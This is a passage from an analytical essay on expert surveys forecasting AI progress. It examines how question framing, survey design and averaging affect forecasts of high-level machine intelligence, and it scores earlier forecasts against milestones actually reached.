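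Some of what ChatGPT made obvious was already available to anyone following language models closely when the survey that put HLMI at 2060 began in June 2022. That same month, Zhang and colleagues wrote that, given the latest language models, AI might already be able to write good high-school essays, but that they knew of nobody who had tested it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, with a median of 2040 for transformative AI. Transformative AI isn't the same event as HLMI, but the estimate shows that someone who had studied the question at length could reach an early date before ChatGPT.

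So the surveyed researchers may have reacted too little before 2022 and then caught up, whereas the usual criticism is that they overreacted in 2023. Work by economists suggests that people make both mistakes. In an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

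Applying this to 2023 requires knowing how strong the new evidence was, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 revealed a lot about how soon machines could do every task, the researchers probably still changed their forecasts too little, but if the systems mostly drew attention to what GPT-3 had already shown, they may have changed them too much.

### Asking the same people again

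To test whether individuals hold steady opinions, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey and asked for their forecasts again. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers about HLMI. Each person saw the same definition and answer format as before.

As a group, the 49 moved their even-odds date from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the overall change was not statistically significant. It appeared mainly in the questions with fixed years, where a test on the raw answers gave a p-value of 0.03, compared with 0.86 for the questions with fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report the group's dates but not how much the typical person's date changed, so large moves in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

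Although the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave similar dates, 2061 and 2060, forecasts may still have moved in between. The new respondents in 2019 gave a date two years later than the 2016 respondents had, even though they were asked about an easier milestone. They would probably have given an even later date under the original definition. Together with the panel's shift to 2076, this suggests that researchers may have grown somewhat more sceptical about HLMI between 2016 and 2019, then less so by 2022.

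AI Impacts set up a larger comparison in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the questions they had seen before. Its summary of the 2022 results doesn't include that comparison. A full analysis would show how much of the movement between rounds comes from people changing their minds.

The most recent evidence comes from the monthly LEAP panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the team sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panelists are not typical conference authors. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they estimated how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

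The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys. Over about nine months, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

This is limited evidence that the opinions are stable, because one level is a wide margin on a scale where most answers fall between 7 and 9. If each panelist's two answers were drawn independently from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, 74% of the pairs would still be within one level of each other. To judge how stable the opinions are, one would need to know the spread of the panelists' answers or, better, the correlation between their first and second answers.

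The 26% who moved further split almost evenly between up and down, so the small rise in the average hides much of the individual movement. Some of those panelists presumably raised or lowered their forecasts because of something they learned, while others may have had no settled view to return to. If so, little can be inferred from stable group averages about how firmly any one person holds an opinion, and the same could be true of the ESPAI.

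### Movement since 2023

Forecasts elsewhere have continued to move earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and update forecasts, went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The wait fell from 16 years to 6. Two years of that drop are due to the passage of time. The other eight cut the remaining wait by more than half, a proportionally larger revision than the researchers made in 2023. Metaculus defines the event differently and its participants change as well, but they choose to spend time on forecasting. If large revisions were a sign that people hadn't thought about the question, forecasts on Metaculus should have moved less than those in a 15-minute survey of conference authors.

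The researchers' revision in 2023, Metaculus's from 2023 to 2025 and LEAP's rise from 2025 to 2026 were all in the same direction. A run like this can mean that forecasters are absorbing the evidence too slowly, since a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict their next revision from their last one. It can also mean that the news kept surprising them. If HLMI arrives by 2047, anyone who gave that a 35% chance in 2022 will have to raise their forecast to 100%, and in hindsight the rise will look predictable even if each revision was a sensible response to what was known at the time.

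## Does sensitivity to framing show that a belief lacks evidence?

The argument against the researchers' forecasts assumes that rewording a question doesn't change a well-grounded answer. Survey experts assumed something similar for decades. In 1951 Stanley Payne wrote that people with strong convictions would give about the same answer however heavily an interviewer loaded the question, and that wording could sway only opinions that had not "crystallized". In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, Krosnick and Schuman (1988) list many others who thought so and note that hardly anyone had tested the idea.

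The assumption is clearly right in some cases. An astronomer will give the same date for the next solar eclipse whether the form asks for years or for probabilities. But people can give unstable answers for at least four reasons:

1. No relevant evidence exists, so nobody can do better than guess.
2. Relevant evidence exists, but the respondent has not considered it.
3. The respondent has considered the evidence, but it is sparse, so it supports only a tentative probability.
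4. The respondent has a settled view, and the question measures it badly.

A guess is ungrounded if the person has no evidence or ignores the evidence available. An opinion based on weighing a little evidence is grounded, though imprecise. If the question is flawed, the opinion behind the answer may still be sound.

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering a survey question into four stages: people interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine them into a judgment, and fit that judgment to the response options. Wording that affects the first or last stage can change the answer while leaving a sound opinion intact. If the wording changes what people retrieve, they probably had no settled opinion to report.

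### Answers from people who have no opinion

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, in both directions. Converse concluded that some people had a fixed view and that the rest had none and answered more or less at random, to hide their ignorance or to please the interviewer. He called these random answers "non-attitudes".

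Under this theory, a share s of people never change their answer and everyone else answers at random, so the correlation between two interviews should be s, whether they are two years apart or four. Genuine changes of mind would accumulate, so the correlation would fall as the gap grew. The prediction of a constant correlation was almost exactly right for the question on power and housing and close for the others.

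But Christopher Achen pointed out in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a fixed view, and the question adds random noise to it. If V is the variance of the true views and E the variance of the noise, the correlation between any two interviews is

V / (V + E),

which doesn't depend on the time between them either. A correlation of 0.3 could mean that 30% of people have an opinion and 70% have none. It could also mean that everyone has an opinion and noise accounts for 70% of the variation in the answers. So even repeated interviews with the same people, which the AI surveys mostly lack, may not reveal whether the fault is in the opinions or in the questions.

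Converse's explanation is also about the respondents, not the evidence. Plenty of information about housing policy was available in 1956. A survey alone can't show that evidence doesn't exist, because people may answer at random about things that others know well.

AI researchers seem as willing as anyone to answer questions they haven't thought about. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents could skip every question but one, yet on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

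In 1992, John Zaller proposed a less drastic theory, in which most people hold many partly conflicting considerations and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind at that moment. If single considerations vary with a standard deviation of σ and k of them come to mind independently, the answer has a standard deviation of about σ/√k. Answers based on eight considerations would therefore vary half as much as answers based on two. A researcher could know a great deal about AI progress and still give an unstable date if they recall only a little of that knowledge when asked.

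### Judgments constructed on the spot

Psychologists have found similar instability in people who had complete information. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but then put a higher price on the second. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money.

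Slovic's explanation is that people often have no ready-made preference, so they construct one when asked, and the kind of answer required affects how they construct it. Because a price is an amount of money, being asked for one draws their attention to the amounts they could win.

The survey's two answer formats might work in a similar way. A researcher asked for a year may start by imagining how HLMI would come about, while one asked for a probability may start with doubts about whether it will.

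The gamblers knew the exact odds and payoffs, so their inconsistency can't have come from missing evidence. However, the casino result only partly applies to forecasts, because taste should affect a forecast much less than it affects a choice between bets.

### How much evidence lies behind a probability

In 1921 John Maynard Keynes distinguished between how probable the evidence makes a claim and how much evidence there is, which he called weight. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

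One coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed. If every bias was equally likely before any tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the chance rises to 50.5% for the tested coin and 92% for the untested one.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability resilience. To measure it, he took a set of possible new facts, found the largest change that any of them would make to the probability, and subtracted that change from one. If the set contains only a run of ten heads, the resilience is 0.995 for the tested coin and 0.58 for the untested one. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that the weight of evidence usually shows up in this stability rather than in the probability itself.

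Low resilience explains why AI researchers' forecasts might change a lot after ChatGPT's release, but not why they should differ between two forms of a question on the same day, because a new wording adds no evidence. People will say 50% for the untested coin in any format, even though they have no evidence about its bias. So low resilience doesn't by itself make answers depend on wording, and a stable answer doesn't prove good evidence.

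Sparse evidence can lead to framing effects in another way. Joyce and others think that it often supports a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a researcher's evidence is compatible with any probability from 25% to 60% that HLMI will arrive within 20 years. The researcher has to give one number, and the evidence gives no reason to prefer one part of the range to another, so the wording of the question can affect which number they pick. If they answer 30% in one format and 50% in the other, they have not ignored any evidence or made a mistake in reasoning. The gap shows only that the range is at least 20 points wide.

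### Whether firm opinions resist rewording

Krosnick and Schuman tested Payne's idea with 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. In each experiment, a random half of the respondents heard one version of a question and the rest heard another. The interviewer then asked how strongly people felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

One question was whether America's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. People were more likely to choose whichever answer they heard last.

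| Said the oil would run out | Heard that answer first | Heard it last | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 7.8% | 16.7% | 2.4 |
| Not very certain | 28.7% | 47.0% | 2.2 |

The effect was twice as large among uncertain respondents when measured in percentage points, as Payne would have expected, but about the same in both groups when measured in odds. Krosnick and Schuman rely on the odds because a percentage that is already close to zero can't fall much further.

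Their other experiments depend less on the choice of scale. In 1979, putting a different question first changed answers about abortion by 10 points among people who were certain of their view and by 28 among people who found the issue difficult. But in three repeats of the experiment, the difference between the groups was small, and in one it was reversed. On import restrictions, changing the order of the questions shifted answers by 31 points among the certain respondents and by 23 among the uncertain ones. Across all 27 experiments, the measures of intensity, importance and certainty didn't separate people who were sensitive to wording from people who weren't.

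This is a problem for Payne, but it counts less against the premise about evidence, because a person can be very certain about something, such as oil reserves, without having read anything about it. Krosnick and Schuman mention two earlier studies that found slightly larger effects when people hadn't heard of a subject or didn't know or care about it. A single question about certainty may also be too crude a measure. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, used several measures of attitude strength, taken three weeks before the experiment, and found that attitude strength did affect how susceptible people were to context effects.

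### Doctors with good statistics

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. Others read the same figures stated as deaths, starting with 10 during the operation. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery after reading about survival and only 50% after reading about deaths. At least a third of the physicians would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other version, even though they had medical training and the relevant statistics.

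So framing effects can occur where the evidence is excellent. But the physicians were choosing a treatment, while the AI researchers were making forecasts. The physicians presumably believed the same survival figures in both versions. The word "deaths" made the risk of the operation more troubling, which changed their choice without changing what they thought would happen.

Donald Redelmeier and colleagues did an experiment in 1995 that is closer to forecasting. Doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for the possible diagnoses. One group saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. Another group saw the same list with three more diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69% on average. In a related experiment, each physician estimated the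 probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, only one of which could happen. The average probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164%.

These doctors had relevant training, and hospitals keep good records of how heart attack patients fare, but naming three diagnoses still multiplied the odds by 2.2. The survey's answer formats had almost the same effect on AI researchers, multiplying their median odds of HLMI within 20 years by 2.3. Professionals with much better evidence can therefore show a framing effect about as large as this one. What sets AI researchers apart is the 21-fold difference in odds between the questions about tasks and occupations, unless respondents took those questions to be about different events.

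### When the wording is a clue

Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still convey different information, because people choose their words for a reason. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) give the example of a cup of water, which people are more likely to call "half empty" if it was full before. A surgeon who quotes the death rate instead of the survival rate may likewise be hinting that the operation is riskier than usual, and a patient who takes the hint is responding to evidence.

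AI researchers may likewise have taken the fixed-probabilities format as a hint that a milestone will arrive, since the format more or less presupposes it. The college graduates who read about lightning deaths before estimating the risk of extinction may have thought that the team considered extinction about as unlikely as death by lightning.

But a hint should have little effect on someone who already knows a lot. In a simple model, a respondent averages their own estimate with the one the wording suggests:

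answer = (w × own estimate + h × hint) / (w + h),

where w and h are the weights they give to each. Suppose a researcher's own estimate is 30 years, and one version of the question hints at 10 years and another at 50. If their own knowledge counts nine times as much as the hint, they will answer 28 and 32. They will answer 20 and 40 if the two count equally. So Sher and McKenzie's point can clear a respondent of irrationality, but if a mild hint doubles the forecast, the respondent can't have had much else to go on.

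### Why the size of the effect matters

Philosophers have debated a similar question about ethics. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. Whether an act is wrong doesn't depend on how someone describes it, so if people's intuitions change with the description, some of those intuitions must be false. He concluded that nobody should trust a moral intuition without independent support.

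Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in 2016 that framing effects alone don't show that intuitions are unreliable. It depends on how likely the wording is to determine what people think, and in her analysis of the experiments, most people would have had the same intuition under either description.

How much framing reduces the reliability of answers depends on how many people it sways. A person who gives opposite answers to two equivalent descriptions is wrong about one of them. If each person sees one description, chosen at random, about half of those swayed by the wording will give a wrong answer because of it. In a famous problem about a deadly disease, Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of people preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. The wording therefore swayed at least 50% of people, and if one option really is better,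 it made at least a quarter of the answers wrong. If it had swayed only 10%, about one answer in twenty would have been wrong because of the wording, and the intuitions could still be fairly reliable.

The same reasoning applies to forecasts. When two wordings produce answers that differ by a factor of r, at least one answer must be off by a factor of √r or more from the answer the evidence best supports. For the two answer formats, r is 2, so the minimum error is a factor of 1.4. For example, if the evidence supports 24 years and the two groups say 17 and 34, each group is off by a factor of about 1.4. For tasks and occupations, the minimum error is a factor of 2, assuming the questions describe the same event. For the college graduates' estimates of extinction from AI, it is a factor of more than 700.

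Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is therefore strong against the graduates' numbers and fairly weak against the dates for HLMI. A forecast with an error of 1.4 can still distinguish "within a few decades" from "centuries away". But these are only minimum errors, and the answers to both wordings could be much further off in the same direction.

### How much the AI researchers had thought about it

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This was the top answer on a five-point scale, and AI Impacts illustrated it with "This has been a particular interest of mine". The low percentages suggest that many respondents had not considered the evidence, but they exclude people who chose the next answer down, "a lot", which was for those who had thought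 enough to have their own views.

It isn't clear how many people had reached that point. The published table whose figures for extremely bad outcomes can't be right puts 1,113 people, or about 41% of respondents, in the group that had thought about social impacts a lot or a great deal, and 621 in the group that had thought little. However, the labels on these two groups may be swapped. In that table, 68% of those who had thought little gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance, so their median must be above 10%. The next table gives that median as 10% for people who had thought less and 15% for people who had thought more. Unless the tables divide people up differently, one of them has the labels reversed. If it is the first, only about 23% had thought a lot.

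On either reading, most respondents had not thought enough about the social impacts to have their own views. The share who had not thought enough about timing is probably higher, since fewer people gave the top answer to that question.

They also had little time to form a view during the survey. The 2,752 people who answered questions about milestones faced 17,793 of them in total, and each question required three numbers, so the average person had to supply about 19. The team expected the whole survey to take a median of 16 minutes, which would give the average person about 50 seconds per number if they spent no time on anything else.

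Few respondents seem to have compared their views with their colleagues' either. When the team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", yet the middle 70% of forecasts ranged from 7 to 50 years. Evidence was available, including long-run trends in computing and detailed estimates that a few specialists had published. The most likely explanation for many respondents' sensitivity to framing is that they hadn't looked at this evidence.

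But more thought might not have helped them much. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review of forecasts that use explicit models of AI progress. The median dates ran from 2052, in a model that compares computers with biological brains, to beyond 3000, in one that counts the insights still needed. The people who built these models had all considered some evidence carefully. They weren't all forecasting exactly the same event, but dates nearly a thousand years apart suggest that the evidence was too sparse to determine the date.

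Bad measurement also contributed to the framing effects. Besides the possible confusion over what counts as a task, some people misunderstood the fixed-years format. They were supposed to give the total probability by each date, but some seem to have divided 100% among the three dates. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, a 30% chance in the next 10 and a 40% chance in the 20 after that should answer 30%, 60% and 100%. If they misread the question, they will write 30%, 30% and 40%, and will seem to think HLMI has only a 40% chance of arriving within 40 years.

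The team discarded answers that added up to 100%, but only if the same person had also given falling probabilities in response to another question. This removed answers from 67 people. Others who made the same mistake may have remained in the data, and their answers would have made the fixed-years dates later. The fixed-years format did produce later dates than the other format, but nobody seems to have checked how much of the gap this mistake explains.

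### Comparing people who have thought more and less

One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the gap between answer formats is smaller among people who have thought more about the subject.

| Main cause of the gap | Gap among people who have thought a great deal |
|---|---|
| No evidence exists | About as large as among others |
| Respondents haven't considered the evidence | Much smaller |
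| The evidence is sparse | Somewhat smaller at most, and people would give wide ranges if allowed to |
| The question measures badly | About as large, until someone explains the question |

No one seems to have published an analysis of this kind. Grace and colleagues compare the dates from the two formats, and they compare the catastrophe estimates of people who had thought more with those of people who had thought less, but they don't combine the two comparisons.

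The closest result comes from the model in which Zhang and colleagues found that answer format had a significant effect and the other factors, including familiarity with AI safety, did not. (The coefficient for format was −0.57 on the logarithm of years, which is a reduction of 43%, not the 57% that the paper reports.) The result for familiarity only shows that people familiar with AI safety gave similar dates to everyone else. The team would have had to test the interaction between familiarity and format to find out whether format affected these people less. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of factors they tested.

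The public data from 2023 should be enough for a rough test of whether the gap between HLMI formats is smaller among people who had thought a great deal about timing. If they made up 7.6% of the 1,712 people in the survey's comparison of formats, there were about 130 of them, or 65 in each format. Judging by the spread of the raw answers, the difference between this group's gap and everyone else's would have a standard error of about 0.17 on a logarithmic scale, on which the doubling between formats is 0.69. If the gap vanished in this group, the difference would be about four standard errors, which would be easy to detect. If the gap only halved, the difference would be about two standard errors, and the result would be ambiguous.

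People who choose to think about AI timelines may differ from others in many ways, and they may overstate how much they have thought. Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects*, also looked at how quickly people answered, which doesn't rely on what people say about their own opinions. A randomized experiment would be better still. A survey team could give a random half of the respondents a summary of the evidence and ten minutes to consider it, then ask each respondent the question in one of the two formats. If the gap between formats closed only among those who had read the summary, most of the instability must have come from people not having considered the evidence.

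### The version of the premise that survives

The premise has to be narrower than Payne's. The lung cancer experiment shows that it must be about probabilities, not choices. It also can't apply where a wording gives people important information, or where they understand two wordings differently, as they may with tasks and occupations. The doctors who judged diagnoses had good evidence and still shifted by a moderate amount, so the conclusion has to depend on the size of the shift. The conclusion can also only be about the evidence people used, because they may have overlooked better evidence.

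The strongest defensible version of the premise applies when two wordings ask for the same probability, people understand them in the same way, and neither wording gives them much information. A large gap between the answers then shows that the evidence people used did not narrow the answer to a range smaller than that gap. The two answer formats for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) come closest to meeting these conditions, except among people who misread the form.

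## Checking the forecasts against what happened

AI has now reached some of the milestones in the surveys, and others are overdue, so anyone can compare the researchers' forecasts with events. Accuracy is a separate test from stability. Most people guessing the number of sweets in a jar would give a different number if asked again, yet the average of their guesses is often close. So whether the researchers' answers change with the framing doesn't prove whether their combined forecasts are accurate.

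### What averaging can repair

Averaging many answers works when people make independent mistakes, because guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. It doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes.

Suppose AI will reach some milestone in 30 years. Each researcher's answer contains a personal error, typically about 20 years in one direction or the other. The wording of the question also makes everyone who reads it answer 15 years too late. The typical error of an average of n answers, in years, is then

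√(15² + 20²/n).

| Answers in the average | Typical error in years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 16.3 |
| 100 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 |

A hundred answers are enough to remove nearly all of the personal error, so adding nine hundred more barely reduces it further. The total error stays at 15 years or more however many people respond.

A second wording may help. If it makes people answer 10 years too early, the two groups will average 45 and 20 years, and the combined average of 32.5 is only 2.5 years off. But if the second wording makes people answer 35 years too late, the groups will average 45 and 65 years, and the combined average of 55 is further off than the first group's 45.

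The survey team can see how far apart the two groups' forecasts are, but not whether the truth lies between them. In 2023, answers in one format implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, answers in the other implied 34 years, and the combined forecast was 24. Combining them helped if the right answer is around 24 years. If it is 8 or 80, both groups were wrong in the same direction, and the combined forecast is more accurate than one group's but less accurate than the other's.

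Besides seeing the same wording, respondents read the same papers, use the same systems and hear the same rumors, so they may make similar errors. If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, an average of thousands of answers is only about as accurate as an average of three independent ones (1/0.3 ≈ 3.3).

Averaging forecasts still helps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament whose answers are now known. The median forecast was more accurate than those of individual participants by about one standard deviation. But it did not beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, so the participants probably shared some errors that taking the median could not remove.

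### The 2016 forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the forecasts for 32 narrow milestones with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. The survey team had defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of choosing to, but outsiders can't observe what a lab could do. Levermore therefore allowed an extra year, comparing forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with results after six and a half.

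He judged that AI had reached 10 milestones, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. He was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15, which indicates how many cases were debatable.

He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a milestone AI reached and 0 for one it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Another copy of the analysis gives 0.19, but his published table of forecasts and outcomes yields 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times more distant and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer, so the overall pace in the 2016 forecasts was about right.

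The score is less impressive as a measure of how well the researchers predicted which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Choosing 31% would have required knowing that about ten would arrive, which the researchers got right, but varying their forecasts between milestones barely improved their score.

The forecasts still had some value. Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones at random and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, which is better than that but still worse than the researchers' score. The correlation between the researchers' probabilities and the outcomes is about 0.3, though with only 32 milestones, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten.

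According to Levermore, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The median respondent expected AI to write simple Python programs in ten years, and it could do so after five. Respondents to the same survey expected superhuman play at the game *Angry Birds* in four years, but AI had not achieved it after six and a half. These errors partly cancelled out in the total.

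In this survey, the dates for automating every task and every occupation were 77 years apart. The milestone forecasts had framing effects too. One group, asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a Top 40 song, said in ten years, while the other, asked for the chance within ten years, said 27.5%. But the effect was less consistent for milestones than for HLMI. Levermore checked ten milestones and found that the fixed-years format produced later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. Unstable opinions can therefore contain useful information about the near future, at least about the general pace.

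Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the first date in the other format was 2026. Those ten-year forecasts can now be checked. Many others can be too, because the 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least even odds within ten years, according to Grace and colleagues. Scoring them all would roughly double the evidence about that survey.

### The 2022 forecasts and the problem of undecided milestones

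The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also checked the 2016 survey, using the median answers. By his dates, 17 of the 32 milestones could be scored by 2023. Six had come early, six were overdue, and five had arrived within about a year of the forecast. He called this accuracy "mind-boggling".

Then he scored the 2022 survey, which had the same milestones and mostly new respondents. AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

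AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 respondents thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about the past, and so taken the question to mean something harder. Alexander tests this explanation with five more milestones, which his judges ruled that ChatGPT met when it came out a few months after the survey closed. Respondents could not have dismissed those as trick questions, and their median forecasts for them still ranged up to ten years.

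The count of nine early and none late partly reflects when he did the scoring. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 no milestone could yet be late, and only those that had come early had a result. Any scoring done before the last date has passed has this bias, which makes forecasters look too cautious because the milestones that will turn out to be late are still undecided.

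The bias doesn't fully excuse the respondents. If their 10% dates had been sound, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have arrived before those dates, but eight already had. Language milestones made up a large share of the eight, so they may reflect one big surprise rather than eight separate ones.

Alexander suggests that the researchers did equally little forecasting in both years. He cites Platt's Law, a joke that AI is always 30 years away. People may say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 to mean that a problem is hard but manageable. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the 2016 group will look prescient and the 2022 group foolish, although both answered out of the same habit.

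His test is to see how far the forecast dates moved in six years. They would not have moved if respondents had stuck to a calendar date, and would have moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same wait. The median milestone moved three years later. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 milestones and found that 15 had moved later since 2016. A shift to later dates is strange after six years of rapid progress, but it fits the idea that many people were choosing a reasonable-sounding wait. Habit can't explain why the median dates for publishable mathematics, the Putnam competition and a bestselling novel moved 29, 24 and 14 years earlier.

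### Mathematics and code

More has happened since those two analyses. The table below gives the even-odds dates from each survey. The 2016 and 2022 dates are Alexander's medians, and the 2023 dates come from the averaged curves, so small differences between columns mean little. In the 2016 survey, for example, the median for school essays is 2023 and the averaged curve gives 2026. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues published exact numbers for only the slowest milestones and placed the rest within ten years.

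| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | By early 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Almost certainly by November 2026 |
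| Write a novel good enough to be a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | By 2033 | Undecided |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Probably by November 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | November 2026 |

The largest miss is in the last row. The 2023 question mentioned the Millennium Prize problems as examples, and respondents put even odds 27 years away. Three years later, in November 2026, AI solved one of these problems by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

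The forecast was 24 years too late, and it would still be far off even if the AI had some help, which a strict judge might count against it because the question required a solution "without more input from humans". If anything, the survey's definition of feasibility makes the error slightly larger, because a lab that proves something in November could presumably have started earlier and still finished within a year.

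Whether AI has met the other two mathematical milestones has to be inferred. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Putnam is for undergraduates, but a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should be able to match them. It should also be able to prove ordinary publishable theorems. The remaining doubt is whether AI can also come up with such theorems, as that milestone requires, because proving an existing conjecture doesn't show this ability.

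The researchers also misjudged the gap between milestones. In 2023 they expected AI to prove publishable theorems at least 12 years after it could write a bestselling novel, and to solve long-standing mathematical problems at least 17 years after. No event has clearly shown whether AI can write a bestseller, since a book can be good enough for the list without reaching it, and readers may avoid a book because a machine wrote it. But even if AI could write one the day after the survey closed, it reached both mathematical milestones within about three years.

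If the chance of solving a long-standing problem had been the same every year, even odds after 27 years would imply about an 8% chance within three. The early solution could have been luck, but this is the same kind of error as in 2022, again in a field where AI had recently begun to progress quickly.

The coding milestones are harder to date because nobody has formally judged whether AI has met them. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of building a website that processes payments and of fine-tuning an existing language model. The forecast date for even odds was 2035 for replicating a machine-learning paper and 2042 for writing one good enough for a leading conference.

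The first two milestones were probably reached earlier than forecast. By the end of 2025, the best AI score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model, was 1.13, where human experts score 1. By May 2026, AI could complete three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability. These tests don't match the survey's wording, and the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. They are also weak evidence about whether AI can produce research papers, which requires choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It is safest to leave both paper milestones undecided, although doing so favors forecasters who predicted later dates.

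### How other forecasters did

If the researchers' errors came from spending 15 minutes on subjects they hadn't thought about, specialist forecasters should have done much better. Some did when forecasting AI, but others did worse than the researchers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place the same year as the 2022 survey, and its participants spent far longer on the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probabilities they assigned to the progress that occurred.

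| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The conference authors seem to have forecast competition mathematics better than either group, since their median date for the Putnam was 2027. The comparison is loose because the contests differ, but the authors' haste evidently didn't make their forecasts worse on every question.

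Over all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Neither beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the machines did. So although the forecasters underestimated AI, they were not biased against technology in general.

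The forecasts in a later survey, by the group AI Digest, were more accurate. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that helped analyze the results, describes most respondents as junior AI professionals who expected HLMI soon and thought it might be disastrous.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
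| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
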